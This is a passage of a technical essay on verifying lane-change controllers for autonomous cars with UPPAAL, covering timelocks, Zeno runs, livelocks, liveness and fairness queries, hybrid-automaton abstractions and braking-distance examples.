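- **The passing of time.** Take a location with the invariant x ≤ 3 and an edge that leads straight back to it, with no guard and no reset. An action is always possible there, so it is not a deadlock, but x can never exceed 3 and time stops for the whole network. Hilscher and colleagues write that they took care to avoid such timelocks in their controllers. A[] not deadlock does not check for them.
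- **Success for any given car.** The definition concerns the network as a whole. E has no competitor and can always act again sooner or later. If A and B were stuck for ever in locations with no time limit, E's actions alone would make the query true.

### Which controller UPPAAL checked

The paper does not make clear which version of LCP the two queries ran on. Schwammberger presents the collision result as a verification of the 2011 controller and only afterwards describes the changes that remove the livelocks. But the UPPAAL automaton presented as the controller of all three cars already contains those changes, which are a fixed waiting time in q1 and an extra waiting location.

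The answer probably makes little difference for collisions, because the changes only make cars wait and both versions have the same condition for turning a claim into a reservation. Schwammberger also reports finding no safety violation with other numbers of cars and up to 16 lanes. The running times are harder to interpret, because changing the waiting times also changes the number of zones UPPAAL has to explore.

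### One layout and all layouts

Within its layout, the collision check covers every order in which the three cars can claim, withdraw and reserve, and every real-valued delay that the time limits allow. A simulation could only sample these. The result holds only for the particular whole numbers used as time limits.

The check establishes mutual exclusion, meaning that two processes never use the same resource at once. Here the processes are the controllers of A and B, and the resource is the stretch of a lane where their intervals overlap. The exact positions hardly matter as long as A and B can still conflict. If B started at 14 instead of 12, every call to intersect would return the same answer and UPPAAL would explore the same states. If B started at 16, A and B would never conflict, so the check would not test how the protocol resolves conflicts.

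Even the choice of starting lanes limits what UPPAAL examines. A starts in a higher-numbered lane than B, each car moves one lane at a time, and the two can never be in the same lane. A therefore stays above B on every run, so UPPAAL never visits a state with B above A. Because the controller treats all cars alike, there is no reason to expect a different result in those states, but the query did not verify this.

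Neither the proof by Hilscher and colleagues nor Linker's machine-checked version has these limits. Each of the three results covers something that another leaves out.

| | Cars | What the result is about | Keeping distance within a lane | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilscher and colleagues | Any number | The automaton LCP | Assumed, as premise A2 | People |
| Linker | Any number | Any controller that obeys two rules | Assumed, as the rule DC | Proof assistant |
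| Schwammberger | Three | A UPPAAL version of LCP | True because all speeds are equal | Model checker |

The UPPAAL model doesn't require assumption A2, because its cars can never get closer to each other. It shares the other premises of the hand proof, including perfect knowledge.

The layout in the UPPAAL model therefore satisfies every premise of the hand proof, so the theorem already implies that it is collision-free. The UPPAAL check is still useful because, unlike either proof, it works through an automaton mechanically and can expose a missing guard or a wrong reset in the version it is given. An engineer who changes the controller can also repeat the check in seconds, whereas someone would have to reread the proof.

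Extending the result from three cars to any number requires an argument that UPPAAL does not supply, such as the induction in the hand proof. Later work on the same family of protocols combines UPPAAL with separate proofs. In 2017, Olderog and Schwammberger combined UPPAAL queries with a proof by induction for a protocol that broadcasts hazard warnings. Schwammberger's *Distributed controllers for provably safe, live and fair autonomous car manoeuvres* (2020) uses a spatial logic to prove the safety of a controller for intersections, and UPPAAL to examine liveness and fairness.

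### When an invariant holds back another car

A model checker searches only the runs that the model allows, so a model can pass a safety check because it leaves out the dangerous runs. In a UPPAAL model of traffic, an invariant can exclude those runs.

Behrmann and colleagues define a network so that the invariants of all its automata must hold together. An action is possible only if the state after it satisfies every invariant, so UPPAAL blocks any step by B that would make A's invariant false. This can happen when A's invariant refers to shared data such as res and clm, but not when it only limits A's own clock, as x ≤ t_lc does in q3, because no other car changes that clock.

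LCP has two invariants of this kind. In q2, where a car holds a claim that overlaps nothing, the invariant requires pc(c) to be false for every car c. Suppose A is in q2 with a claim on lane 1, and B, in lane 0, is about to claim lane 1 too. B's claim would make pc(B) true for A and break A's invariant, so UPPAAL's rules prevent B from making it. In effect, A's controller would be stopping B's driver from signalling.

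The same invariant means that A's controller can never take the edge from q2 back to q0, which withdraws the claim. A can take this edge only if pc(c) is true for some car c while A is in q2, but under the invariant pc(c) is false for every car whenever A is in q2.

Hilscher and colleagues evidently intended something else. They write, about their version with helpers, that if another car makes a claim overlapping E's, one of the two cars withdraws. The new claim is thus possible, and the controllers detect it and respond. Some definitions of timed automata support this reading, because they allow an automaton to be in a location whose invariant is false, although time cannot pass until it leaves. A would then have to withdraw at once unless B did so first.

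Schwammberger says that the UPPAAL controller uses cc() and pc(c) "exactly in the same manner" as the original controller uses the formulas. Taken literally, this puts the invariant into the UPPAAL model and makes the withdrawal edge from q2 useless. But Schwammberger also describes a livelock in which A and B circle through q0, q1 and q2 without any time passing. This requires the withdrawal edge, because the other route from q2 to q0 goes through q3 and takes t_lc. Either the UPPAAL model does not have the invariant in this form, or the description of the livelock is imprecise. The existence of a livelock is not enough to determine which, because A and B can also block each other by moving only between q0 and q1.

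The collision result is sound in either case. The edge from q2 to q3 has its own guard, which requires pc(c) to be false for every c when A reserves the lane. Without the invariant, B could make its claim while A was in q2, but A still could not reserve the lane until the conflict was gone. Any runs the invariant removes from the model are therefore free of collisions.

If the invariant is in the model, UPPAAL has not tested whether withdrawal from q2 works, because no run contains a conflict that arises after a car has checked its claim. A real car needs this part of the controller because it cannot stop another driver from signalling. The liveness results also depend more on the invariant than the collision result does, because the invariant would remove the runs in which one car's claim makes another car give up.

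The invariant of q0, which is cc, carries a different risk. It has no effect if the controller is correct, but it can hide a fault. A faulty version of LCP might reserve lanes without checking pc. If B is driving in lane 1, in location q0, and A tries to reserve the same space, the reservation would make cc false for B, so UPPAAL rules out A's step and no collision appears. In the three-car model, the search would still find the fault on another run, where B has just made a claim of its own and is in q1, whose invariant does not mention collisions. But if B were a car that never changes lanes, it would stay in q0 forever, and A[] not Observer1.unsafe would hold for the faulty controller.

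An engineer can test for this trap with one more query. Behrmann and colleagues recommend simple reachability queries as sanity checks, for example whether a sender in a communication protocol can send a message at all. Here the query would ask whether A can ever be in q2 while its claim intersects B's claim:

E<> LCP(A).q2 and intersect(clm[A], clm[B])

If the answer is no, the model excludes the conflicts that the withdrawal edge is meant to resolve. Schwammberger does not report such a query.

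The repair is to remove pc from the invariant of q2 and keep it in the guards. This change alone would let A detect a conflict and keep its claim until t_o. UPPAAL's urgent channels prevent that, because time cannot pass while a synchronisation on such a channel is possible. Edges that use urgent channels may not test clocks, but the withdrawal edge tests only pc, so it can use one. If it sends on an urgent broadcast channel, which needs no receiver, B can still make its claim, and one of the two cars must act before more time passes.

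## Liveness: whether a car ever gets to change lanes

A lane-change controller can be free of collisions and deadlocks without ever letting a car change lanes. In *More Features in UPPAAL*, David and Larsen describe a railway version of this problem, in which trains on several tracks share one bridge. A gate controller that stops every train is safe, and only a liveness property rules it out. When Schwammberger checked a liveness property for the lane-change protocol, the original controller failed. After two repairs, UPPAAL reported that two cars both get to change lanes even when they compete for the same lane.

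### How UPPAAL looks for a run that never succeeds

To check A<> p, UPPAAL searches for a complete run on which p is never true. Such a run may loop, get stuck, or let time pass forever while every car stays in its lane.

A leads-to query `p --> q` requires the same search from every reachable state in which p is true. UPPAAL's documentation gives the example of an automaton that always recovers from its first fault but can loop forever after its second, so `Fault --> Recover` is false. For lane changes, such a query checks that the car eventually changes lanes every time it needs to, not just the first time.

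Searching for loops takes more work than searching for collisions, because the tool can discard fewer zones. Suppose a car may repeat its claim only within 10 seconds of first signalling, and must leave at least 1 second between attempts. Clock y measures the time since the first signal, and clock x the time since the latest attempt. After the first repeat, x = 0 and y is between 1 and 10. After the second, x = 0 and y is between 2 and 10, so the new zone lies inside the old one. A search for a collision can drop the new zone, since any collision reachable from it is also reachable from the old one. A search for an endless run cannot treat the new zone as a return to the old one, because that would create a false loop: the car can repeat its claim at most ten times. *Certifying Emptiness of Timed Büchi Automata* (2020) shows the same effect on another automaton.

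*Zone-based verification of timed automata* (2022) describes the usual remedy, which is to close a loop only when the two zones are equal. The search then produces far more zones than a search for a reachable state. Some algorithms still discard smaller zones where this cannot create a false loop, and they perform well in practice. In the worst case, deciding a liveness property is PSPACE-complete even given the complete graph of zones with the smaller ones already merged, whereas answering a reachability question from that graph takes only polynomial time.

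*Why liveness for timed automata is hard* (2021) describes advances on liveness as "much less spectacular" than those on reachability. It also gives a reason to check liveness anyway, since a simple liveness test exposed a typing error in a benchmark model of a network protocol.

### Zeno runs and timelocks

UPPAAL's definition of an endless run requires infinitely many steps but not infinite time. A Zeno run, which fits infinitely many actions into a finite time, therefore counts as a counterexample. Gómez and Bowman (2006) give a small example in *Compositional Detection of Zeno Behaviour in Timed Automata*. An automaton has two locations, each with the invariant x ≤ 1, and an edge in each direction that resets x. It can jump back and forth endlessly at time 0, but it can also wait up to one time unit before each jump, so time can also pass without limit.

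If the edges did not reset x, time would stop at x = 1 and the automaton would be in a timelock, a state from which time can advance only by a bounded amount. Gómez and Bowman distinguish three ways a model can get stuck, and the deadlock query detects only two of them.

| Stuck state | Can actions continue? | Can time pass without limit? | Does A[] not deadlock fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure-actionlock | No | Yes | Yes |
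| Time-actionlock | No | No | Yes |
| Zeno-timelock | Yes, endlessly | No | No |

Timelocks can make a safety result worthless. Bowman and Gomez (2006) point out in *How to stop time stopping* that UPPAAL may confirm a safety property only because time stops before the model reaches the bad state. No real system can stop time, so the built system may still reach the bad state.

Zeno runs that the automaton could leave at any moment do not affect safety results, because an unreachable state stays unreachable however fast the automaton runs. But they can make a liveness check report failures that cannot happen on a road, such as a car that never gets its turn because two others act infinitely often within one second. Gómez and Bowman therefore hold that a liveness check must ignore Zeno runs to be meaningful. *Efficient Emptiness Check for Timed Büchi Automata (Extended version)* (2011) describes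 two ways to do so. The engineer can reject any model with a Zeno run as faulty, or transform the automaton so that the search finds only runs on which time goes on forever. UPPAAL's definition of A<> includes neither, so the person who builds the model has to deal with Zeno runs.

### Testing a controller for Zeno runs

The quickest test for Zeno runs inspects the automaton's loops and needs no search. A loop is strongly non-Zeno if one of its edges resets a clock and an edge in the same loop can fire only when that clock has reached at least 1, so going round the loop takes at least one time unit. Bowman and Gómez credit this test to Tripakis. If every loop in every automaton passes, the network has no Zeno runs. Gómez and Bowman relaxed the condition so that only loops that visit no location twice need checking, and where two loops synchronise with each other, only one has to pass.

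The controller LCP has three such loops for each direction in which a car can change lanes:

| Loop | Where it resets x | Lower limit on x | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0, q1, q0: claim and withdraw | Nowhere | None | Fails |
| q0, q1, q2, q0: claim, pass the check, then withdraw | Entering q2 | None | Fails |
| q0, q1, q2, q3, q0: change lanes | Entering q2 and q3 | x ≥ t_lc when leaving q3 | Passes if t_lc is at least 1 |

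Both loops in which the car gives up fail the test, but this does not prove that a Zeno run exists, because another part of the model may slow the loop down. Gómez and Bowman give an exact criterion for a network already combined into a single automaton. A Zeno run can go round a loop if and only if the automaton can reach a state in that loop where the clock values satisfy all the loop's guards and invariants at once and every clock the loop resets is zero. A reachability check can therefore answer the question. LCP's first two loops meet the clock part of the criterion, since x = 0 satisfies every clock condition in them.

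UPPAAL users can also add a test automaton with one location, which has the invariant t ≤ 1 and a loop that fires at t = 1 and resets t. If the query t==0 --> t==1 holds, a full time unit eventually passes on every run, and the model has neither Zeno runs nor timelocks. If the query fails, the engineer cannot tell from the result alone which of the two is present. The test also requires a leads-to search over the whole model, and a method that is efficient in all cases is unlikely to exist. *Coarse abstractions make Zeno behaviours difficult to detect* (2011) states that deciding whether a timed automaton has a Zeno run is PSPACE-complete.

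### A livelock that takes no time

Schwammberger gave each car i an observer automaton, Observer(i). When the car claims a lane, its controller sends a message on a channel and the observer moves along with it. When the car reserves the lane, a second message takes the observer to a location named success. The first liveness query, number 9 in the paper, asks only whether at least one of the three cars succeeds:

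A<> (Observer(A).success or Observer(B).success or Observer(E).success)

The query failed for the original controller, although it should be easy to satisfy because E has no competitor. In the counterexample, A and B claim lane 1, detect the conflict, withdraw and claim again infinitely often without any time passing. This livelock is also a Zeno run, and it goes through the loops that fail the test for strong non-Zenoness.

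Under UPPAAL's rules, E could act between any two steps of A and B, because the original controller lets it claim and reserve a lane without delay. E starves in this run only because it is never selected to act. Schwammberger writes that E cannot take any transition because no time elapses, which is not quite what the rules imply.

The repair is a fixed waiting time, t_w. Schwammberger added the invariant x ≤ t_w to q1 and the guard x ≥ t_w to the edges that leave it, so a car keeps each new claim for exactly t_w before it acts on the result of its check. The edge into q1 must also reset x, or the invariant would soon prevent the car from entering q1. With t_w at least 1, every loop in LCP takes time, so A and B can no longer keep E from acting by looping endlessly within a single instant. UPPAAL confirmed query 9 in less than 0.5 seconds.

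This first fault reflects the model more than the protocol. Real controllers need some milliseconds for every decision, and other cars need time to notice an indicator. The original automaton set no lower limit on these times, so UPPAAL included runs in which they were zero.

### A livelock that could happen on a road

The next query, number 10, asks whether one particular car i succeeds:

A<> Observer(i).success

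With only the first repair, this was true for E but false for A and B. Time now passes in the counterexample, but A and B still repeatedly conflict over lane 1, and neither ever turns its claim into a reservation.

Suppose t_w is 1 second. A claims lane 1 at 0 seconds and B claims it at 0.5. At 1 second A sees B's claim and withdraws, then tries again at 1.2. At 1.5 seconds B sees A's new claim and withdraws, then tries again at 1.7. At 2.2 seconds A sees B's new claim. If both cars keep this rhythm, each always has a claim in place when the other checks. No step is too fast for a real car, and two drivers with their indicators on could behave in much the same way, so the fault is in the protocol itself.

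Schwammberger's second repair adds a location, q_wait, where a car must spend between 1 and 4 time units. The model doesn't fix the exact time, so UPPAAL checks every value in that range. UPPAAL then confirmed query 10 for both A and B in less than 2.7 seconds each. The paper numbers this pair of results as query 11.

| Who has to succeed | Original controller | With t_w | With t_w and q_wait |
|---|---|---|---|
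| At least one car (query 9) | False | True | True, since A succeeds |
| E (query 10) | False | True | Not reported |
| A, and likewise B (queries 10 and 11) | False | False | True |

### What the second repair leaves unexplained

A<> is a strong claim because it must hold on every run the model allows, including runs that would be extremely unlikely on a road. An uncertain waiting time makes endless mutual blocking improbable, but does not by itself rule out the run on which the cars' waiting times take the worst values every time. So it is worth trying to construct a run on which A or B never succeeds, using only the rules in Schwammberger's text.

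In LCP, all three cars could stay in q0 for ever without trying to change lanes, because the only invariant of q0 is cc, which sets no time limit. Under UPPAAL's definition, this run refutes queries 9, 10 and 11. Since UPPAAL confirmed query 9, its model must force cars to make a claim, for instance through a time limit in q0 or an urgent channel for claims. The text mentions neither. With either one, the liveness results would apply only to cars that always try to change lanes. A leads-to query from the first claim to success would not need this restriction.

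Suppose both cars wait equally long, with t_w = 1, and both claim lane 1 at time 0. At time 1 both have to leave q1, but a timed automaton performs one action at a time. If A withdraws first, its claim is gone when B checks, and A has to stay away for at least one time unit. B finds no conflict, moves on to q2 and can reserve the lane. Equal waiting times therefore don't block both cars in the model, but they could on a road, where both cars might see the conflict and decide to withdraw before noticing that the other has withdrawn too. To include such runs, the modeller would have to separate the moment when a car checks for a conflict from the moment when it acts.

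**The cars take turns blocking each other.** In this example, t_w is 2, both cars always wait the minimum of 1 time unit, and B starts 1.5 time units after A.

| Time | Event | Claims on lane 1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A claims lane 1 | A |
| 1.5 | B claims lane 1 | A and B |
| 2 | A finds the conflict and withdraws | B |
| 3 | A claims again | A and B |
| 3.5 | B finds the conflict and withdraws | A |
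| 4.5 | B claims again | A and B |
| 5 | A finds the conflict and withdraws | B |

The state at time 5, including the clock values, is the same as at time 2, so the cars can repeat these steps for ever. Time keeps passing, no two events have to coincide, and neither car reaches q2. A similar run exists for every positive integer t_w. With t_w = 1, each car has to make its claim at the instant the other is about to check, which timed automata permit.

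Two cars can block each other forever. Suppose B finds lane 1 free, changes into it and stays there. A, in lane 2, claims lane 1, finds B's reservation, withdraws, waits and claims lane 1 again. LCP lets a car choose freely between the lanes on either side, so A may never try lane 3, even though the space beside it there is free. If the model also forces B to keep trying to change lanes, B can claim lane 2, where A is driving, every time. Each car then waits for a space that the other never leaves, and no choice of waiting times prevents this.

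The last two runs would make query 11 false for A. UPPAAL reported that the query is true, so the model it checked must contain at least one restriction that excludes these runs, but the paper's text does not state what it is. It could be a rule for choosing lanes, a different position for q_wait, or something in the observers. The caption for the observer automaton also mentions a potential collision as a second outcome, besides a completed lane change, and the text does not explain how the queries use this outcome. The published description is therefore not enough to reproduce the liveness result for A and B, or to tell which rules a real car would have to follow for that result to apply to it.

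The turn-taking run is possible only because a car can return from q_wait before its rival has finished checking, which suggests lengthening the shortest wait. If it were longer than t_w, say 3 time units with t_w = 2, the rival would always check while the first car was still waiting. The rival would find no conflict and could reserve the lane, provided it did so before the first car came back. With two competitors, one would then be able to change lanes, but the other might still be blocked forever by a car that stays where it is.

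### Deadlines in place of "eventually"

If a car has to change lanes within T seconds, liveness becomes a safety property. David and Larsen call this bounded liveness and check it with an extra clock. In their railway model, a clock z starts when a train approaches the bridge, and UPPAAL computes the smallest and largest values that z can have while the train is crossing. With six trains, these are 7 and 125 time units.

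For lane changes, the observer can carry the clock. Suppose it enters a location named trying when A makes its first claim, resets z at that moment, and leaves the location when A reserves a lane. The query for a deadline of 60 time units is

A[] (Observer(A).trying imply z <= 60)

The turn-taking run refutes this with a finite trace. After about twenty rounds of three time units each, A is still trying and z exceeds 60.

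For such a query to mean what the engineer intends, the observer must not reset z on later claims. Otherwise z would time only the latest attempt, and the query could hold for a car that never succeeds. The query must also test z while the car is still waiting, because a car that waited forever would satisfy a query that tested z only on success. David and Larsen's queries test the clock only on the bridge, but they are paired with leads-to queries, which rule out endless waiting.

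Zeno runs have the opposite effect on deadlines to their effect on A<>. In the first livelock, A and B claim and withdraw endlessly at time 0, so z stays at 0 and the run satisfies every deadline. A timelock is more dangerous, because it can stop z just short of the limit on all runs and make the query true for a controller that never changes lanes. An engineer who replaces a liveness property with a deadline should rule out timelocks first.

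### Fairness

Schwammberger says that the repaired controller does not guarantee fairness, since either A or B could get the right to change lanes arbitrarily more often than the other. The queries would not detect this, because A<> is satisfied once a car has changed lanes a single time. Schwammberger's later slides, *Distributed Controllers for Provably Life and Safe Car Manoeuvres on Freeways* (2019), describe liveness as all cars changing lanes "from time to time", but the formula and query on the slides require only one lane change per car. A leads-to query that starts from every new attempt would come closer to that description.

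A leads-to query still doesn't limit how often other cars may go first. B could have to wait while A changes lanes five times before B's first success, fifty times before its second, and so on, without violating the query. To prevent this, the controller has to keep some record of which cars have waited. David and Larsen's gate controller queues stopped trains and restarts them in order of arrival, so a train's waiting time has an upper limit that UPPAAL can calculate.

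Cars on a motorway have no gate controller. Schwammberger suggests that a car that has gone first often enough should let the other go first, or that the model should attach a price to each unsuccessful claim. Another suggestion is to use random simulations to estimate how probable unfair behaviour is, which would show whether runs like the turn-taking one matter in practice.

Later work took up fairness for intersections, where cars claim and reserve parts of the crossing. Schwammberger's thesis describes fairness there as "no queue-jumping". One extension of the crossing controller lets the cars agree on an order by exchanging messages, without a central authority. It guarantees both fairness and bounded liveness, and its designers checked it with UPPAAL Stratego, a version of UPPAAL that can also compute strategies. Such rules suit intersections better than motorways, because cars approaching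 an intersection form an obvious queue, while the group of cars competing for space in a motorway lane keeps changing.

### The cost of another car

Queries 9 and 11 took far less time than the 48 seconds UPPAAL needed to rule out deadlock in the same traffic layout, although liveness is generally harder to check. This is probably because UPPAAL can stop exploring a run once the observer reaches success, since that run can no longer be a counterexample. In query 9, no car gets further than its first reservation, whereas for the deadlock query UPPAAL has to follow the cars through every combination of lanes they can reach.

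These times do not last when the model grows. Schwammberger found that each additional lane added about 50 milliseconds. Additional cars were a different matter:

| Cars | Time for query 11 |
|---|---|
| 3 | Less than 2.7 seconds |
| 4 | 1,025 seconds |
| 5 | No result within a day |

Adding the fourth car multiplied the time by about 380. If a fifth did the same, UPPAAL would need four and a half days. Each car adds a controller, an observer and a clock, and UPPAAL must combine their locations and clock values with those of all the other cars. An extra lane adds only another value to the arrays that store claims and reservations.

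Four cars is a small number for checking liveness. A car on a three-lane motorway may have one car ahead, one behind and several on either side, all of which can affect whether it finds a gap. The hand proof extends the collision result to any number of cars by comparing them two at a time, but there is no obvious way to do the same for liveness. A car may be able to get past any one of its neighbours and still wait forever, because a different one blocks each attempt.

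### Traffic without gaps

In dense traffic, no controller can be both safe and certain to change lanes. Suppose the cars in the target lane all drive at the same speed and leave no free stretch as long as the controlled car's safety envelope. Any reservation in that lane would overlap another, so a safe controller never makes one, and the car never changes lanes if the traffic stays like this. A liveness theorem therefore needs a premise about the other cars, for example that a large enough gap repeatedly appears beside the controlled car.

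The gap also has to stay open long enough. A car that has just withdrawn may spend up to 4 time units in q_wait, and after its next claim it spends another t_w in q1. With t_w = 1, a gap of 5 time units is long enough, provided that no rival claims it and the car does not delay in q0 or q2. A gap of 3 time units might open and close while the car is waiting, and this could happen every time. So q_wait, which keeps A and B from blocking each other, also makes each car slower to take a gap.

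Schwammberger's three-car model avoids the issue, because all cars drive at the same speed and gaps open only when a car changes lanes. In a larger model, an engineer could express the assumption that gaps appear as an extra automaton that opens a gap at least every so many seconds and keeps it open for a set time. The leads-to query would then show that the controller uses such gaps, but engineers would have to measure real traffic to find out whether it provides them.

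Cars can also create gaps by cooperating. Bischopink (2023) proposes a method for this in *Enforcing Timing Properties in Motorway Traffic*. Each car has its own requirements with deadlines, expressed in a logic that adds time to Multi-lane Spatial Logic. It works out sequences of traffic situations that would satisfy its requirements and sends them to a central unit, perhaps at the roadside. The unit combines the proposals, looks for accelerations that achieve one of the combinations, and sends each car instructions.

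In Bischopink's example, car A follows car B at a distance of 21 units, both at speed 4, and has to reduce the distance to 15 after exactly 5 time units while B's speed stays constant. Bischopink states that A has to change its acceleration twice, to 0.75 at the start and to −6 after 4 time units. The arithmetic does not support this. On that plan the distance is already 15 after 4 time units, whereas a constant acceleration of 0.48 reduces the distance by ½ · 0.48 · 5² = 6 units, to 15, after exactly 5 time units. The error does not affect the method, which tries increasing numbers of acceleration changes until adding more no longer helps.

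Bischopink proves that if the unit finds a plan, all the cars' requirements hold up to the chosen time limit, and that if it finds none, no plan exists. The unit may have to check every combination of one proposal per car, which comes to 100,000 combinations for five cars with ten proposals each. Bischopink had not yet implemented the method and leaves open whether it would be fast enough to use on a motorway. When no plan exists, the cars can still avoid a collision because each has reserved enough space to stop, but at least one will not get what it asked for in time.

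## Controllers of cars that accelerate and brake

Schwammberger's cars all drive at the same constant speed, and the hand proof does not address speed because premise A2 assumes that every car keeps its distance. On a real motorway, drivers often change lanes because speeds differ. Suppose car E, driving at 25 m/s, moves into a lane 15 m ahead of car B, which is driving at 30 m/s. If an equal-speed model represents each car as an interval that covers only its body, the gap stays at 15 m on every run and UPPAAL finds no collision. On the road, B gains 5 m every second and reaches E after 3 seconds unless one of them changes speed.

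B can easily prevent this if E keeps its speed. To slow to 25 m/s before the 15 m gap closes, B has to brake at 5²/(2 · 15) ≈ 0.83 m/s², well below the limit of 3 m/s² in UN Regulation No. 157. But if E makes an emergency stop, B hits it even if both cars start braking at 8 m/s² at the same instant. A car braking at that rate from speed v needs v²/16 metres to stop, which is 56.3 m for B and 39.1 m for E. B needs 17.2 m more than E and has only 15 m. They collide after 3 seconds, with E still moving at 1 m/s and B at 6 m/s.

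| Assumption | Gap B needs | Is 15 m enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Both cars always drive at the same speed | Any | Yes |
| E keeps its speed and B brakes at 1 m/s² | 12.5 m | Yes |
| Both brake at 8 m/s² at the same instant | 17.2 m | No |
| E stops dead and B brakes at 8 m/s² | 56.3 m | No |

The safety envelope of the claim-and-reserve protocol corresponds to the last row, because B's reservation contains its whole braking distance. With correct envelopes, the protocol would prevent this lane change. The equal-speed model cannot check whether the envelopes are correct, because it takes their sizes and distances as given.

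### Hybrid automata

A model that includes speed needs variables that change at rates other than 1. *Verification of Hybrid Systems* (Doyen, Frehse and colleagues, 2018) defines a hybrid automaton, which has locations, edges, guards and invariants like a timed automaton, but real-valued variables in place of clocks. Each location also has a flow condition, usually a differential equation, which determines how the variables change while the automaton stays there. Taking an edge, called a jump, can set variables to values other than zero. A timed automaton is the special case in which every variable x is a clock, with ẋ = 1.

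The example has three variables, the gap g and the speeds v_B and v_E. In every location, ġ = v_E − v_B. In the location Follow, v̇_B = 0, and in the location Brake, v̇_B = −8. Unlike a clock, g can shrink, stay constant, or change at a rate that depends on other variables.

No algorithm can decide, for every hybrid automaton, whether it can reach a given state. In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) proved that the problem is undecidable even for timed automata with a single added stopwatch, a variable that either runs at rate 1 or stands still. Their proof uses the halting problem for two-counter machines, as Linker and Hilscher's does for MLSL. Lecture slides from the Chennai Mathematical Institute outline the idea for a variable that runs at double speed. A clock value of 1/2ⁿ stands for a counter at n, so adding one to the counter means halving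 the clock value. To halve it, the automaton guesses when to start a new clock and the double-speed variable together. If the double-speed variable equals the stored value when the automaton compares them, the new clock shows half that value.

UPPAAL offers stopwatches, but according to DTU's *Stopwatches in UPPAAL*, a check that uses them may never finish, and because the tool approximates, it may fail to confirm a property that holds.

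Henzinger and colleagues also identified a class for which reachability is decidable, the initialised rectangular automata. In these, each variable's rate stays within an interval, such as 2 to 4. The automaton never compares variables with different rates, and whenever it changes a variable's rate interval, it gives the variable a new value that does not depend on the old one. An automaton with n such variables translates into a timed automaton with 2n + 1 clocks, which tracks the smallest and largest possible values of each variable.

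A car does not fit into this class because its position changes at a rate equal to its speed, not at a rate within a fixed interval. Its speed also doesn't jump to an unrelated value when the driver switches from accelerating to braking. A timed automaton can therefore represent a car's motion only through an abstraction, a simpler model with a known relation to the detailed one.

### When a safety result carries over

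Doyen and colleagues define an abstraction as a mapping that assigns an abstract state to every state of the detailed model. It must map initial states to initial states and unsafe states to unsafe states, and every step of the detailed model must have a matching step in the abstract model. Any run of the detailed model that leads to a collision therefore has a counterpart in the abstract model, so if the abstract model is safe, the detailed model is safe too. The detailed model can be safe even when the abstract model is not, because the abstract model may contain extra runs that no car could perform.

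Suppose B brakes at 1 m/s² from the moment E enters its lane, and E keeps its speed. B matches E's speed after 5 seconds, by which time it has closed 12.5 m of the 15 m gap. A crude abstraction records only that the speed difference lies between 0 and 5 m/s during those 5 seconds. This allows B to close up to 25 m, so the model contains a collision that cannot happen.

The remedy Doyen and colleagues describe is to split a location into several with tighter bounds. Dividing the 5 seconds into n equal pieces reduces the largest possible loss of distance to 12.5 · (1 + 1/n) metres. Five pieces give exactly 15 m, which is still too much, and ten give 13.75 m. A timed automaton can represent this with ten locations that last half a second each. A whole-number variable holds the gap in centimetres, and each edge subtracts the most that B could have gained, starting with 250 and ending with 25.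 UPPAAL can then prove that the cars do not touch, and the result applies to the real motion because the bounds include it.

The equal-speed model leaves out every run in which the cars' speeds differ, so it is not an abstraction in this sense. Its safety result applies only to cars that drive at equal speeds. The model can still reveal faults, because real cars can drive at equal speeds, and a collision in the model could then happen on the road.

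### Why liveness is harder to transfer

An abstraction with loose bounds often fails a liveness check that the real system would pass. If the gap beside E may take any value within some range, the model includes a run on which the gap is always half a metre too short, although real traffic may never behave like that. The engineer can add a rule that excludes this run, but must then show that the rule doesn't exclude any run that real traffic could produce.

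The opposite error is more dangerous, because the abstraction can make a blocked car appear to succeed. An abstraction must match every step of the detailed model, but it can also add steps where the detailed model has none. Suppose E can stay on a slip road for at most 4 seconds in the detailed model, and the gap it needs opens after 5. The run ends in a timelock at 4 seconds, when E can neither wait nor move over. An abstraction that rounds the limit up to 6 seconds still contains every step of the detailed model, but it also lets E wait for the gap. The invariant then forces E to move over within the 6 seconds. The A<> query for a lane change is therefore true for the abstraction, although E never changes lanes in the detailed model.

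The translation by Henzinger and colleagues always preserves finite runs, but their proof that it preserves infinite runs requires starting values, rates and newly assigned values to be bounded. For example, suppose a variable can start at any positive number, falls at rate 1 and must not go below zero. Every run eventually ends, but runs can be arbitrarily long. In the timed automaton, the variable's largest possible value starts at infinity and stays there, so the automaton can run forever.

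### Linking the protocol to the car's motion

Olderog, Ravn and Wisniewski, in *Linking Spatial and Dynamic Models for Traffic Maneuvers*, keep the protocol and its proof, and replace the MLSL formulas with comparisons of distances that sensors can measure. Their equations for a car include engine and brake torque, air resistance and the distance to the car ahead. From these they derive a safety distance d_s = v²/(2b) for a car at speed v with braking power b, assuming that the car ahead stops instantly. Before it reserves a lane, the controller checks three conditions:

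- The car ahead in the target lane is more than d_s away.
- The car behind in the target lane is further away than the longest braking distance of any car.
- No car on the far side of the target lane is signalling to enter it.

Together these conditions are stricter than the original check, so the new controller can only make lane changes that LCP would also allow, and the safety theorem carries over. Olderog and colleagues point out that the controller also permits fewer lane changes. If the fastest cars drive at 130 km/h and all brake at 8 m/s², E needs 81.5 m behind it and 39.1 m ahead, even if the car behind is a slow lorry. The conditions also require room for the distance E travels while crossing, which is another 100 m for a crossing that takes 4 seconds. In busy traffic such a gap may never appear, so the link to LCP does not guarantee liveness.

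The distance controller proposed to satisfy premise A2 switches between full throttle and full braking, and there is also a smoother version. The controller steers the gap towards a target d, which is the braking distance at the speed limit. A constant k determines how quickly it corrects a gap that is too small. Other researchers have used UPPAAL to synthesise a cruise controller for the same task.

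Their safety claim for this controller needs an extra condition. In one counterexample, the speed limit is 31 m/s, so d is 60 m, and k is 0.01. B approaches a stationary car at 30 m/s, brakes from 60 m away and stops about 4 m behind it. The car ahead then accelerates at 2 m/s² to 25 m/s. B follows at almost the same speed, because k is so small that B rebuilds the gap slowly. When the car ahead reaches 25 m/s, the gap is about 10 m and B needs more than 37 m to stop. B would hit the car ahead if it now stopped dead, which is allowed under the claim. The published proof does not cover this case because it assumes that B is at least d behind whenever it accelerates.

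A later part of the same proposition requires B to be able to brake harder than the car ahead ever does, which rules out the collision. But this condition does not establish A2, because B's reservation overlaps that of the car ahead at a gap of 10 m. To prevent the overlap, the design would need at least a further limit on k.

### Proofs in differential dynamic logic

Differential dynamic logic (dL) handles decisions and motion in a single proof. A formula [α]P means that P is true after every possible run of the program α. Such a program can contain assignments, tests written with a question mark, choices written ∪, repetition written *, and differential equations. The following program describes a car that decides at least every ε seconds whether to brake at rate b or accelerate at rate A:

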